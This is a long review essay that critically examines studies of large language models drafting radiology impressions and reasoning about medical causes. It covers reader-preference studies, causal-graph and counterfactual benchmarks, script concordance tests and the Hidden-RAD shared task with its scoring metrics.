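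Radiologists also miss findings. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies. In one large chest X-ray study, the rate of missed findings was 18.5% for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. A high omission rate therefore doesn't prove that a model does worse than radiologists.

Causal reasoning could prevent the impression from omitting a possible obstruction, because asking why the lung collapsed raises that possibility. It wouldn't lead to the nodule in the other lung, which may be unrelated to the collapse. A simple check that the impression addresses every important finding would be more likely to catch the missing nodule.

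A model can also avoid omissions by including too much. *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared impressions for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. The radiologists' impressions averaged 41 words and 2.9 separate items, while those from GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, averaged 75 words and 6.3 items. Hu (2025) similarly found that when ChatGPT and other models summarised Chinese reports, their impressions were largely complete and correct, but not concise enough.

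Causal reasoning could shorten a long list by treating the white lung and the shifted mediastinum as one item, since one collapse explains both. It helps less with ordering unrelated items, because their order should depend mainly on what will happen to the patient if nobody acts, not on what caused each finding.

### Settling on a diagnosis too soon

Premature closure means settling on one diagnosis while others remain possible. In the collapse example, a mucus plug or an inhaled object, rather than a tumour, could have blocked the airway. Asking what else could have produced the findings can bring these alternatives back into consideration, so causal reasoning should be able to catch this failure.

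In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. The models ranged from older ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers presented each case in stages. The model first had to give a differential diagnosis, then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. Medical students marked its answers against the Manual's own.

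The models did worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions, and best on the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models jump to a single answer when clinicians would still keep several possibilities open. Models optimised for reasoning did better overall, averaging 0.76 against 0.67 on a combined score from 0 to 1, but they also did poorly on the differential diagnosis.

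The 80% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is. A model failed a question if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. A model that judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time would get all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82⁸), and so fail 80% of such questions. A final diagnosis presumably has fewer correct options, which makes a perfect answer easier. Rao and colleagues also analysed accuracy in a way that seems to give partial credit, and the gap between differential and final diagnosis was still large, at about 21 percentage points.

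A model fails these questions if it lists too many conditions or if it stops at the first one, so the failure rate doesn't tell us how often premature closure was to blame. The researchers turned off the reasoning setting in models that had one, and no physicians answered the same questions for comparison.

Other evidence is mixed. Jiang and colleagues describe two studies. In the first, from 2025, McCoy and colleagues tested ten models on 750 questions about how much a new piece of information should change a clinician's belief in a diagnosis. The models chose extreme changes too often and "no change" too rarely, which suggests that they commit too readily. In the second, from 2026, Brodeur and colleagues found that an advanced model matched or outperformed physicians at reasoning under uncertainty when both worked from text.

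*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) found something like the opposite of premature closure in ward-round records that models wrote for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek's differential diagnoses earned a near-perfect average of 4.98, but physicians were better at stating the patient's current diagnosis. GPT-5.1 tended to include the right diagnosis among the alternatives without putting it first.

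### A familiar answer despite the details

The effusion draft, which gives the familiar diagnosis and ignores the shift, is the clearest example of what advocates of causal reasoning worry about.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of mistake in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that reasons from the details of the case should choose the new option, but one that looks for a familiar pairing of case and answer might pick the next most familiar option instead.

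All six models did worse on the altered questions. Two reasoning models dropped the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. The other four (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) lost between 26 and 38 percentage points, and Llama fell the most, to 43%. Bedi and colleagues asked every model for a chain of thought, so writing out the steps wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

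They interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely more on patterns than on reasoning. This may be right, but a model could reason properly about the patient and still favour a specific answer over "None of the other answers", perhaps because it had rarely seen that option turn out to be correct. Nobody gave the altered questions to physicians, who might also do worse on them. The test was also small, and the drop for DeepSeek-R1 was about 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 19.

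More recent models do very well on ordinary exams. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. But o3-mini also scored 96% before Bedi and colleagues altered their questions, so high exam scores don't show that newer models are free of the weakness.

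Evidence from open-ended diagnosis is similar. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models by cause. Lack of knowledge explained 19% of the errors by GPT-3.5 and 32% of those by Gemini 1.0 Pro, but almost none of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, three stronger models from 2024. More than 90% of these three models' errors came from ignoring or misinterpreting a key clue.

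Causal reasoning seems best suited to preventing these errors, because the model has the relevant medical knowledge but doesn't apply it to the detail that matters. If the model had to explain every finding, it would have to include the shift. However, a model that omits the shift from its impression may also omit it from its written reasoning.

### When radiologists like the drafts just as much

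The strongest evidence against the need for explicit reasoning comes from Phadke and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. They compared three sets of impressions for 200 scans from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. Four radiologists there had written the original impressions, 50 each. A commercial system from Rad AI wrote the second set, using a model fine-tuned on two to five years of these radiologists' past reports. GPT-4.1 wrote the third set from a detailed prompt that included guidance to reason in steps. Both models received the findings, the reason for the scan and details of how it was done.

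The raters were the four original radiologists, three independent radiologists and three oncologists. They didn't know who or what had written each impression, and they picked a favourite for each case. The paper gives the differences between the shares, which imply these preferences:

| Raters | Preferred the radiologist's impression | Preferred the fine-tuned model's | Preferred GPT-4.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
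| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.7% |

Independent radiologists had no real preference between the fine-tuned model's impressions and those of their colleagues. The original radiologists leaned towards their own impressions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences among oncologists.

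The quality ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3, show a similar pattern. All three kinds of impression averaged between 2.80 and 2.88 for correctness. The original radiologists rated GPT-4.1's impressions the most complete (2.95), followed by their own (2.87) and the fine-tuned model's (2.74). But they rated GPT-4.1's impressions much less concise (1.30) than their own (2.75) or the fine-tuned model's (2.84).

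Average ratings ranged from 1.01 to 1.14 for likelihood of harm and from 1.05 to 1.21 for extent of harm, on scales where 1 means little or no harm. The fine-tuned model wrote the shortest impressions, averaging 34 words.

Independent specialists liked impressions written by a model trained on past reports as much as the originals. Radiologists liked those from a model prompted to reason step by step much less, mostly because it wrote too much. These results seriously challenge the claim that nobody should trust a draft without explicit causal reasoning.

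The earlier reader studies that Phadke and colleagues summarise were less consistent. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues found that radiologists rated a neural network's impressions as equivalent to human ones in 67% of cases. In 2024, Nakaura and colleagues reported that GPT-4 wrote significantly worse impressions and differential diagnoses than radiologists. Sun and colleagues also studied GPT-4 that year. Radiologists rated its impressions below human ones on every measure, but referring physicians found them more coherent and less harmful than human ones.

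One of several reasons not to rely too heavily on Phadke and colleagues' result is that the raters hardly agreed on anything but conciseness. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 for conciseness among independent radiologists, but only 0.03 for correctness, 0.05 for likelihood of harm and 0.03 for the preferred impression. The correctness scores were nearly all high, so the raters agreed that most impressions were fine, but they agreed barely better than chance about which ones weren't.

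Phadke and colleagues attribute this mostly to legitimate differences in judgement. That is plausible for style and emphasis, but two radiologists who disagree about whether an impression is correct can't both be right, unless they mean different things by "correct".

The paper also reports no significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions for either group of radiologists, but its table of comparisons includes one. Independent radiologists rated the extent of possible harm higher for the fine-tuned model's impressions than for the originals (1.21 against 1.12, p = 0.028). With so many comparisons, this may well be chance, but the text should have mentioned it.

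Seven of the paper's 14 authors list Rad AI as an affiliation. The company funded the research and makes the fine-tuned model, and Phadke, who drafted the paper, is a current or former employee. According to the paper, Rad AI had no role in the clinical scoring. Blinding also limited how much the company's interests could affect the raters' choices, but it did not limit their effect on the study's design or the presentation of the results.

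Finally, the fine-tuned model was trained on the same radiologists' reports, so it may have won approval partly by imitating their department's style. A model that learns one department's style matches the writing at other hospitals less closely. *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation* (2024) measured how closely a model's wording matched that of radiologists at two San Francisco hospitals. For MRI, the overlap score was 51 at the main hospital and 25 at the other. Overlap in wording doesn't measure correctness, but a rater may find it easier to approve a draft that sounds familiar.

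### How much room for improvement is there?

We need to know how often radiologists make serious errors to judge how much better drafts could be. The introduction to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates as high as 15% to 20% for reports written under pressure in large Chinese hospitals, and says 3% to 5% of these errors could delay a diagnosis or harm the patient. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 0.5% to 1% of reports contain a dangerous error. This estimate is rough because hospitals differ and the figures cover whole reports, not just impressions.

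If the true rate of dangerous impressions were 0.5%, we would expect one among 200, and there would be a 37% chance of finding none. If causal reasoning cut the rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 impressions in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study the size of Phadke and colleagues' would probably miss it.

Asking raters which impression they prefer makes rare dangerous errors even harder to detect. Even if raters noticed every such error and always rejected the draft that contained it, halving a 1% error rate would change their choices in only about one case in 200. In Phadke and colleagues' study, a nine-point difference in the original radiologists' preferences was not statistically significant. Average harm ratings are not much better. If 199 impressions score 1 and a dangerous one scores 3, the average is 1.01. Preferences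 do show whether radiologists find a draft well written and convenient, which affects whether they will use it.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies and found the same conflict between what clinicians prefer and what is safe. In one study, clinicians judged AI chest X-ray reports to be as good as or better than human ones in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another, although clinically significant errors remained. None of the reviewed studies had a low risk of bias.

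A model that hallucinates in a quarter of its impressions clearly needs improvement, but much of that improvement has little to do with causal reasoning. Most of the errors researchers have counted in generated reports and impressions involve naming the wrong side or vessel, omitting complications, or inventing comparisons. Better training data or a careful check against the patient's record could prevent many of these.

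The evidence for premature closure and familiar but wrong diagnoses comes from teaching cases, exam questions and difficult diagnostic puzzles. None of these studies counted how often a model drafting real impressions writes "effusion" when the shift points to collapse. If this error is rare, causal reasoning can't make impressions much more accurate on average, though it could still matter a great deal to the few patients affected.

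## Can language models reason correctly about medical causes?

Reasoning about causes can prevent a familiar but wrong diagnosis only if the model gets the causes right. A model that reasoned from the false claim that a large effusion pulls the mediastinum towards it would reach the wrong conclusion about the opaque chest, and its reasoning might still look careful. The most direct tests cover pregnancy, blood tests, HIV drugs and intensive care rather than radiology reports, so they are better evidence of whether models can reason about medical causes at all than of how well they would interpret an X-ray.

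### What causes what

In 2025, Mathur and colleagues asked six models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o, LLaMA and OpenBioLLM) to work out what causes what in two groups of patients. One group was 3,856 women in their first pregnancy, and the other was 71 children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. For each group, clinicians chose a list of variables and drew a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The researchers then counted the differences between each model's graph and the clinicians' graph.

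The researchers first asked the models about one pair of variables at a time. One prompt asked whether there was a "causal edge", meaning an arrow, from high lactate in the first 24 hours on ECMO to neurological injury confirmed afterwards. The clinicians had drawn this arrow, so the right answer was yes. But some models said yes to almost every question, often in both directions. LLaMA's answers about the children produced 46 of the 56 possible arrows, and the researchers had to delete 20 to remove loops. Of the 26 that remained, 23 were not in the clinicians' graph. OpenBioLLM, a model fine-tuned on medical text, did about as badly.

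Some of these answers are partly defensible, even though they counted as errors. Cause and effect can run both ways in the body. For example, low blood pressure can make the blood more acidic, and acidic blood can weaken the heart and lower the pressure further. Mathur and colleagues acknowledge such loops, but their graphs don't allow them. A model also lost marks if it said yes to an indirect cause.

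The models did better when the researchers asked for the whole graph at once, with a reason for each arrow. For the children, DeepSeek's graph contained all the clinicians' arrows plus six extra ones, and Claude's differed from the clinicians' graph in four places. The published counts imply that the clinicians drew eight arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have differed in eight places. By this measure, GPT-4o's graph was no better than an empty one, and those of Gemini, OpenBioLLM and LLaMA were worse.

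In the pregnancy group, where there is far more published research, the models' graphs differed from the clinicians' in 16 to 32 places, compared with 32 to 34 for algorithms that had only the patient data. So most of the models' graphs captured a good deal about causes in a well-studied field, but they also included arrows that don't belong. Mathur and colleagues would use such graphs only as rough drafts and correct them with patient data and expert knowledge.

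### Causes in a particular patient

To write an impression, a model has to apply what it knows about causes to one patient. *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios* (Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 99 questions, divided equally among Pearl's three levels, about eight common blood tests. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, answered each question and gave a short reason. Four medically trained raters judged the answers.

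| Level | Example | Answers that most raters judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do 66-year-old male smokers have higher CRP than non-smokers? | 45 of 66 |
| Intervention | If a 63-year-old man with an HbA1c of 9.7 quits smoking, how will it change in four months? | 60 of 66 |
| Counterfactual | If this patient had never smoked, would her HbA1c still be 8.2? | 54 of 66 |

CRP is a marker of inflammation, and HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The models did worst on association, even though it is the lowest of Pearl's levels. Llama, for instance, answered that the smokers would not have higher CRP, which three of the four raters marked wrong. According to the paper's abstract, the models were weakest on counterfactuals, but the raters' votes don't support this.

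The paper's headline scores, 0.80 for o1 and 0.73 for Llama, mainly measure how much the raters agreed with one another, not how often the models were right. They come from comparing each rater's verdicts with the majority verdict.

The raters' approval is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. Llama predicted that the 63-year-old's HbA1c would fall, because quitting smoking reduces insulin resistance and inflammation. All four raters marked this correct and gave the reasoning the best possible score. But people who quit smoking often gain weight, which tends to raise blood sugar, so the change over four months is less obvious than the answer implies. All four raters also approved both Llama's answer that quitting would lower LDL cholesterol and an answer from o1 that smoking has no direct, immediate effect on it. Each answer included a plausible mechanism, but it is hard to see how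 both can be right.

Several of the same researchers found a different pattern in a study of HIV treatment, *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 60 scenarios about drug interactions and side effects, each with a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Seven models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, then answered every question five times.

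The researchers measured agreement with the original answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Model averages ranged from 0.15 to 0.41. Agreement was about 0.12 above the overall figure on associational questions and about 0.12 below it on counterfactual questions.

This may not show that models struggle with counterfactuals, because the original answers also came from models, and some are doubtful. In one scenario, a 30-year-old with HIV and a history of muscle disease takes bictegravir, an HIV drug, and develops a muscle disorder after starting atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The original answer was that the patient would have developed the disorder even without atorvastatin. In 43 of 50 attempts, the models answered that the patient would have avoided it, and their answers were uncertain in the other seven.

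Most experts who reviewed the scenario rated the original answer highly, since the two drugs don't interact. But one pointed out that atorvastatin can damage muscle by itself, which makes "yes" at least defensible. Those 43 answers would still count as disagreement in the study.

The experts also agreed with each other less as the questions moved up Pearl's levels. Their concordance fell from 0.54 on associational scenarios to 0.33 on counterfactual ones, while their average ratings hardly changed (3.55 and 3.37 out of 5). Perhaps the counterfactual questions were just vaguer. More worryingly, the experts complained that many explanations were generic and shallow about mechanisms. Llama 3.3 also attached a link to US treatment guidelines to every scenario it wrote, although it had no internet access to consult them.

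### Knowing a fact and using it

A model can correctly judge whether a causal principle is true and still fail to apply it. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tried to measure the two abilities separately in o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave each model a short clinical passage and a statement, and asked whether the passage supported the statement, contradicted it or did neither. They also asked the model whether the principle needed to answer correctly was true or false.

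One passage reports that 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine, an antibacterial cream. The accompanying statement is that the cream speeds up healing. The passage doesn't show whether this is true, because there was no comparison group and the wounds might have healed as fast without the cream. When the researchers stated outright that a healing rate without a comparison group can't show whether a treatment works, the models almost always classified this as true. But in the main task, some answers treated the 40% healing rate as proof that the cream worked.

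Across all four kinds of task, the models averaged 92% on the principles but only 25% on applying them. They applied them best to causal claims like the one about the cream, getting just under half right. Asking for a chain of thought helped DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o-mini and Llama on these claims, but the other three models did slightly worse with it.

The 25% figure is probably too harsh. The scoring template for causal claims gives "contradiction" as the right answer, but the paper defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true. The cream might well speed up healing, so the right answer by that definition is "neutral". Elsewhere, the paper praises a model for giving that answer about the same passage. If the scoring followed the template, it marked good answers as wrong. The test also had only ten examples of each kind of task, though each model answered them ten times.

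In an example that better illustrates the researchers' point, a young woman has fever, pain in her side and pain when urinating, and a urine culture grows *E. coli*. Her doctor blames a pulled muscle. The models gave inconsistent answers when asked whether she had a urinary infection. One acknowledged that the evidence supported an infection, but rejected the diagnosis because the doctor had said otherwise. No model answered more than a third of such questions correctly. This could easily matter for impressions, since a referral form often contains a mistaken guess.

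In another case, a woman with severe kidney disease takes a full dose of metformin, a diabetes drug that can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in such patients. The models identified this risk when asked about it directly. But when asked whether the treatment would improve her blood sugar and protect her kidneys, one model discussed the drug's usual benefits and did not mention the danger.

However, the direct questions give the model much of the reasoning. A statement such as "metformin is dangerous here because her kidneys are failing" supplies the relevant fact and the reason it matters, so the model only has to recognise them. In the main task, it has to bring them up unprompted, as it would when drafting an impression. The gap may therefore partly reflect the difference between recognising a cause and thinking of it.

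### How far should new information move a diagnosis?

A model has to judge both whether a finding makes a hypothesis more or less likely and by how much. Medical schools test the second judgment with script concordance tests. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes the usual format, in which students read a short case, a hypothesis, and a new piece of information, then rate on a scale how the information affects the hypothesis.

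In an item based on the opaque chest, you might suspect a large right pleural effusion and then learn that the mediastinum has shifted to the right. Is an effusion now much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), as likely as before (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

A script concordance test has no single right answer. Because the test is for ambiguous situations, the score reflects agreement with a panel of experts, as *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains. Under the usual scoring method, if six of ten experts choose −2 and three choose −1, −2 earns full marks and −1 earns half.

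The 750 questions that McCoy and colleagues gave to ten models in 2025 were of this kind. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the models' scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
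| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models optimised for reasoning matched or beat the students on several exams, but did not match the senior residents or attending physicians. As a rough guide to the size of such gaps, *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) found that students averaged 52 on a different exam of this kind, residents 71 and specialists 77.

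The models tended to change their answers too much when given new information, and those trained to reason gave strong answers especially often. In an impression, a model might write that the shift "excludes" an effusion when it merely makes fluid alone unlikely.

One explanation is that training on long chains of thought teaches a model to argue toward a firm conclusion. The earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already found that GPT-4o beat o1-preview, which surprised the researchers. But o3, which is also a reasoning model, scored highest in the final version. These models differ in many ways besides their reasoning training, so the explanation is still a guess.

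Yet o1-preview compared well with physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' 2026 study. The two results needn't conflict, because a model can estimate probabilities well and still disagree with a panel about what counts as "much less likely". One of that study's best-known results, in which the model scored 89% and physicians 34% on questions about managing patients, should be interpreted cautiously. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that the marking scheme awarded points for 22 items without deducting any for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a long list would score well.

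In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used real patients' records instead of an expert panel. They had models estimate the risk that intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then edited only the breathing measurements in the records.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, raised its estimate in at least 97% of cases when the measurements got worse, and lowered it in 87% to 92% of cases when they improved. Stronger evidence changed the estimate more, and neutral information didn't change it. This is better than we would expect from McCoy and colleagues' findings, although the neutral information may have been easier to recognise as irrelevant than theirs.

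Qwen was much worse at ignoring an unreliable earlier estimate. Zeng and Zhang gave it the same measurements each time and changed only the previous risk estimate. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised Qwen's new estimate by 26 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier estimate can carry information about the patient's history, but the researchers had made these numbers up. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average error was 0.59 when the made-up estimate was in the wrong direction and 0.33 when it was in the right direction.

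All eight models tested, which had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, made larger errors on average when shown their own previous estimates. A model that reads last week's impression before drafting today's could similarly carry a mistake forward.

Qwen was also barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator. Its predictions could shift in the right direction in response to a change even when its initial estimate of the patient's risk was poor.

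### Have newer models improved?

The weaknesses have shrunk in some newer models. On the script concordance items, o3 scored nearly ten points higher than o1-preview. On Jullien and colleagues' causal claims, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got between 72% and 77% right, while GPT-4o got between 24% and 32%. Part of this gap could exist because the scoring template favours "contradiction" and the newer models reject claims more readily. Models have also improved steadily on Rao and colleagues' teaching cases, which test clinical reasoning more broadly. Mass General Brigham reports overall scores of 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

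Progress has been uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model on the causal claims, but a preview version had the lowest of the five script concordance scores. The studies with explicitly causal questions didn't include GPT-5 or any later model. Even the 2026 HIV study used GPT-4o and open-weight models of similar age or older. The scores in these studies probably understate what current models can do, but it is hard to say by how much.

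### Recall or reasoning?

A language model can answer a causal question correctly by recalling what it has read instead of reasoning about causes. For example, many articles state that quitting smoking reduces inflammation, so a model can answer an intervention question about smoking and CRP from memory. Bhasuran and colleagues suggest that such widely available knowledge explains why even the small Llama model did well on intervention questions. It could also explain why difficulty didn't follow Pearl's levels. Pearl ranks questions by what somebody would need to know to work out the answer, but a model doesn't need that knowledge if it has already read the answer.

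Their prompt made recall even easier. It included a sample answer stating that age, obesity and smoking are associated with insulin resistance and lead to higher HbA1c. Some test questions were also about how age and smoking affect HbA1c.

For common cases, it may hardly matter whether a model reasons about causes or recalls the answer, since a recalled impression can be just as correct. It matters when a patient has a combination of findings that few texts describe, which is where causal reasoning is supposed to be most useful.

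To tell reasoning from recall, researchers can change a detail so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Bedi and colleagues did something similar when they removed the familiar correct option from exam questions, but they didn't change the patients' details. MamaBench, a 2026 test that Jiang and colleagues describe, has 217 pairs of short cases in maternal and child health. The cases in each pair differ in one clinical detail about the patient that changes the correct diagnosis. A typical error was to keep the diagnosis that fitted the original case.

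For the opaque chest, the obvious version of this test reverses the direction of the shift. A model that ignores the shift would fail, but one that had memorised the textbook rule for both directions would pass. In a harder version, researchers would describe a large effusion over a collapsed lung, where the fluid pushes the windpipe away while the collapse pulls it back, and ask where the windpipe should be. The cases would have to be new, because Radiopaedia's example is online and may have been in a model's training data. If the model kept answering correctly as researchers varied the amount of fluid and the degree of collapse, recall would be a much less likely explanation.

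## What happens when models are asked to write the causes into a radiology report?

Since 2025, several groups have had models write out the causes behind an impression, or reason about an X-ray before reporting on it. This is the most direct work on whether causal reasoning makes impressions more reliable, but much of it measures the quality of the explanations, and better explanations don't necessarily mean fewer errors in the impression. In the largest project, the systems receive the radiologist's final impression as part of their input, so the project doesn't test whether they can write a correct one themselves.

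### Recovering "hidden causality"

That project is Hidden-RAD, a shared task, in which organisers give several teams the same data and score their systems' output. It ran in 2025 at NTCIR-18, a Tokyo conference built around such competitions. In *NTCIR-18 Hidden-RAD Overview*, the organisers, Choi, Cho and colleagues (2025), write that radiology reports state the final diagnosis but often omit the reasoning behind it. They asked teams to build systems that supply the missing reasoning.

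The organisers started from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. For each case, doctors recorded a first impression, the location in the chest, the adjacent level of the spine and a final impression, which they then confirmed using a checklist of about 30 items. One item asks whether the windpipe has moved to one side, which a reader of the opaque chest needs to know. To keep costs down, the organisers collected short answers and had GPT-4 turn them into prose. This prose served as the reference text.

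In the organisers' *task 1*, a system receives a radiology report, along with the X-ray if the team wants it. The system must write a section headed "Causal Exploration" that shows how the findings are connected, for example by linking an effusion to heart failure in the patient's history.

In the questionnaire subtask, a system receives only the doctors' first four answers. The sample values on the Hidden-RAD data page include "pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall) as an impression and "Right Pleural" as a location. The system has to reproduce a text based on the doctors' checklist answers without seeing those answers or the X-ray. It cannot know, for example, whether the doctor noted that the windpipe was central, so it can only use learned patterns to write what is usually true of a pneumothorax. A high score is evidence that a system can guess the typical reasons for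 a diagnosis, not that it can find the reasons in a particular case.

The organisers' own examples also raise doubts about what counts as a cause. In one, the impression is "Pneumothorax", and the expected output is that the two lungs look asymmetrical, which suggests an uneven distribution of air and so confirms the pneumothorax. This is a reason to believe the diagnosis rather than a cause of the pneumothorax, although a reader could still check it against the image.

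In another example, a man had recently fallen. The findings describe a pneumothorax, an effusion, air under the skin and a chest tube. The impression reads "Large mass in the right upper lung. Otherwise, unremarkable." The expected explanation repeats the findings almost word for word and never mentions the mass, so it doesn't explain the impression. It also doesn't address the contradiction between "otherwise, unremarkable" and a chest with a pneumothorax and a tube in it. This may be an error in one slide, but *HIDDEN-RAD2*, Choi, Cho and colleagues' plan for the next round, lists "possible errors in dataset" among the feedback they received.

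### What the teams built

The final ranking for the report subtask lists three teams, with scores of 69.0, 68.2 and 66.0 out of 100. *Optimizing Causality-Based Radiology Reporting with Retrieval-Augmented and Structured Reasoning Approaches*, by Na, Cho and colleagues, describes the method of the winning team, Nash. For each new report, Nash's program retrieved the three most similar training cases and added them to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini wrote seven candidate explanations, and the larger GPT-4o picked one using a checklist.

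Ranjit, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft came second, apparently with an off-the-shelf model, GPT-4o. The leaderboard's automatic scores for their best entry are identical to those they report in *RAD-PHI3 at the NTCIR-18 HIDDEN-RAD* for GPT-4o with the report and the X-ray. They also fine-tuned a small radiology model with 4.2 billion parameters on 1,165 training cases and 10,000 more that Llama 3.3 had written. This model was close behind, at 67.6, and they conclude that such a small model can match large general ones.

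Ranjit and colleagues also ran several reasoning models on the 305 test cases, a rough test of whether a long chain of thought helps a model explain an impression. It didn't improve scores on the automatic measures. From the report alone, o1-mini scored 0.534 and o3-mini 0.532, against 0.535 for GPT-4o. When the models also had the X-ray, o1 scored 0.528 and GPT-4o 0.543. These differences are too small to safely conclude that reasoning hurt.

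Teddysum, a Korean company, came third on the report subtask but won the questionnaire subtask with a score of about 79, ahead of Nash with 74. Its team used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without further training, with a staged prompt to make it explain how the first impression and location lead to the final impression. They also gave the model five passages from RadGraph, a database of radiology terms and relations. The model then wrote several explanations, scored them and chose the best. Nash's entry took the model through four stages borrowed from systematic reviews, in which the model listed possible diagnoses and then screened them.

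Choi and colleagues take Teddysum's score as confirmation that structured reasoning works. To show that, they would need to compare it with the same model's score without the staged prompts, which they don't report. Younggyun Hahm of Teddysum was both an organiser of the task and a member of the winning team. That is a reason to want an outside replication, though it doesn't mean the scoring was unfair.

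The organisers commented that many explanations left out causal links, and that others recovered the links but added unnecessary content. After the organisers published one of their scoring schemes, the teams' outputs became better organised and more often included the main causes, but the best score was achieved before then.

### How the organisers scored the explanations

*Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics* (Cho and Choi, 2025) compares the six measures behind these scores. Three calculate how similar an explanation is to the reference text. BERTScore compares the two word by word, using a language model's numerical representation of each word, while cosine similarity and BioSentVec compare whole sentences or documents.

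Two more scores come from a GPT model prompted to act as a judge and given the reference text. GPT-White awards points under a fixed rubric, while GPT-Black gives bonus points for sound causal reasoning and deducts points for errors. Experts provided the sixth score. In the official total, the two GPT judges count for 25% each, BioSentVec and the experts for 20% each, and the other two scores for 5% each.

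The choice of measure can turn the ranking upside down. These are some of the scores on the questionnaire subtask:

| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.224 |
| GPT-Black | 0.859 | 0.788 | 0.723 |
| Experts | 0.816 | 0.780 | 0.783 |

System A is last on BERTScore and first on GPT-Black, and System C is the reverse. The experts also preferred A. This is decent evidence against using word similarity to judge an explanation. "The mediastinum moved towards the white side" and "the mediastinum moved away from the white side" share nearly all their words, but the first points to a collapse and the second to an effusion. Kumar, Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2026) survey causal methods for report generation in *Looking at Radiology Report Generation through a Causal Lens* and likewise conclude that the usual measures do not capture whether a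 report gets causes and effects right.

It doesn't follow that GPT-Black is a good replacement. Cho and Choi call it the most discriminative measure on both subtasks, judging by the gap between the best and worst systems. Their own tables give these gaps:

| Measure | Gap on the report subtask | Gap on the questionnaire subtask |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.125 |
| GPT-White | 0.063 | 0.087 |
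| Cosine similarity | 0.049 | 0.079 |
| GPT-Black | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| BioSentVec | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| Experts | 0.012 | 0.036 |

GPT-Black has the widest gap on the questionnaire subtask, but only narrowly. On the report subtask it ranks fourth of six, and BERTScore's gap is about four times as wide. A wide gap is not enough to make a judge good, because random scores could produce one too; the judge has to score the better explanations higher.

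The experts are the best available check on that, and they disagreed with the GPT judges on the report subtask. GPT-White and GPT-Black both ranked Teddysum's system last of five, but the experts ranked it joint first. Cho and Choi write that Nash's system earned the highest expert score, 0.689, although two others in the same table have 0.694. They also write that "Model A" did best "again" on the questionnaire subtask, which suggests that one system won both subtasks, but the scores show that Model A is Nash's system in one table and Teddysum's in the other.

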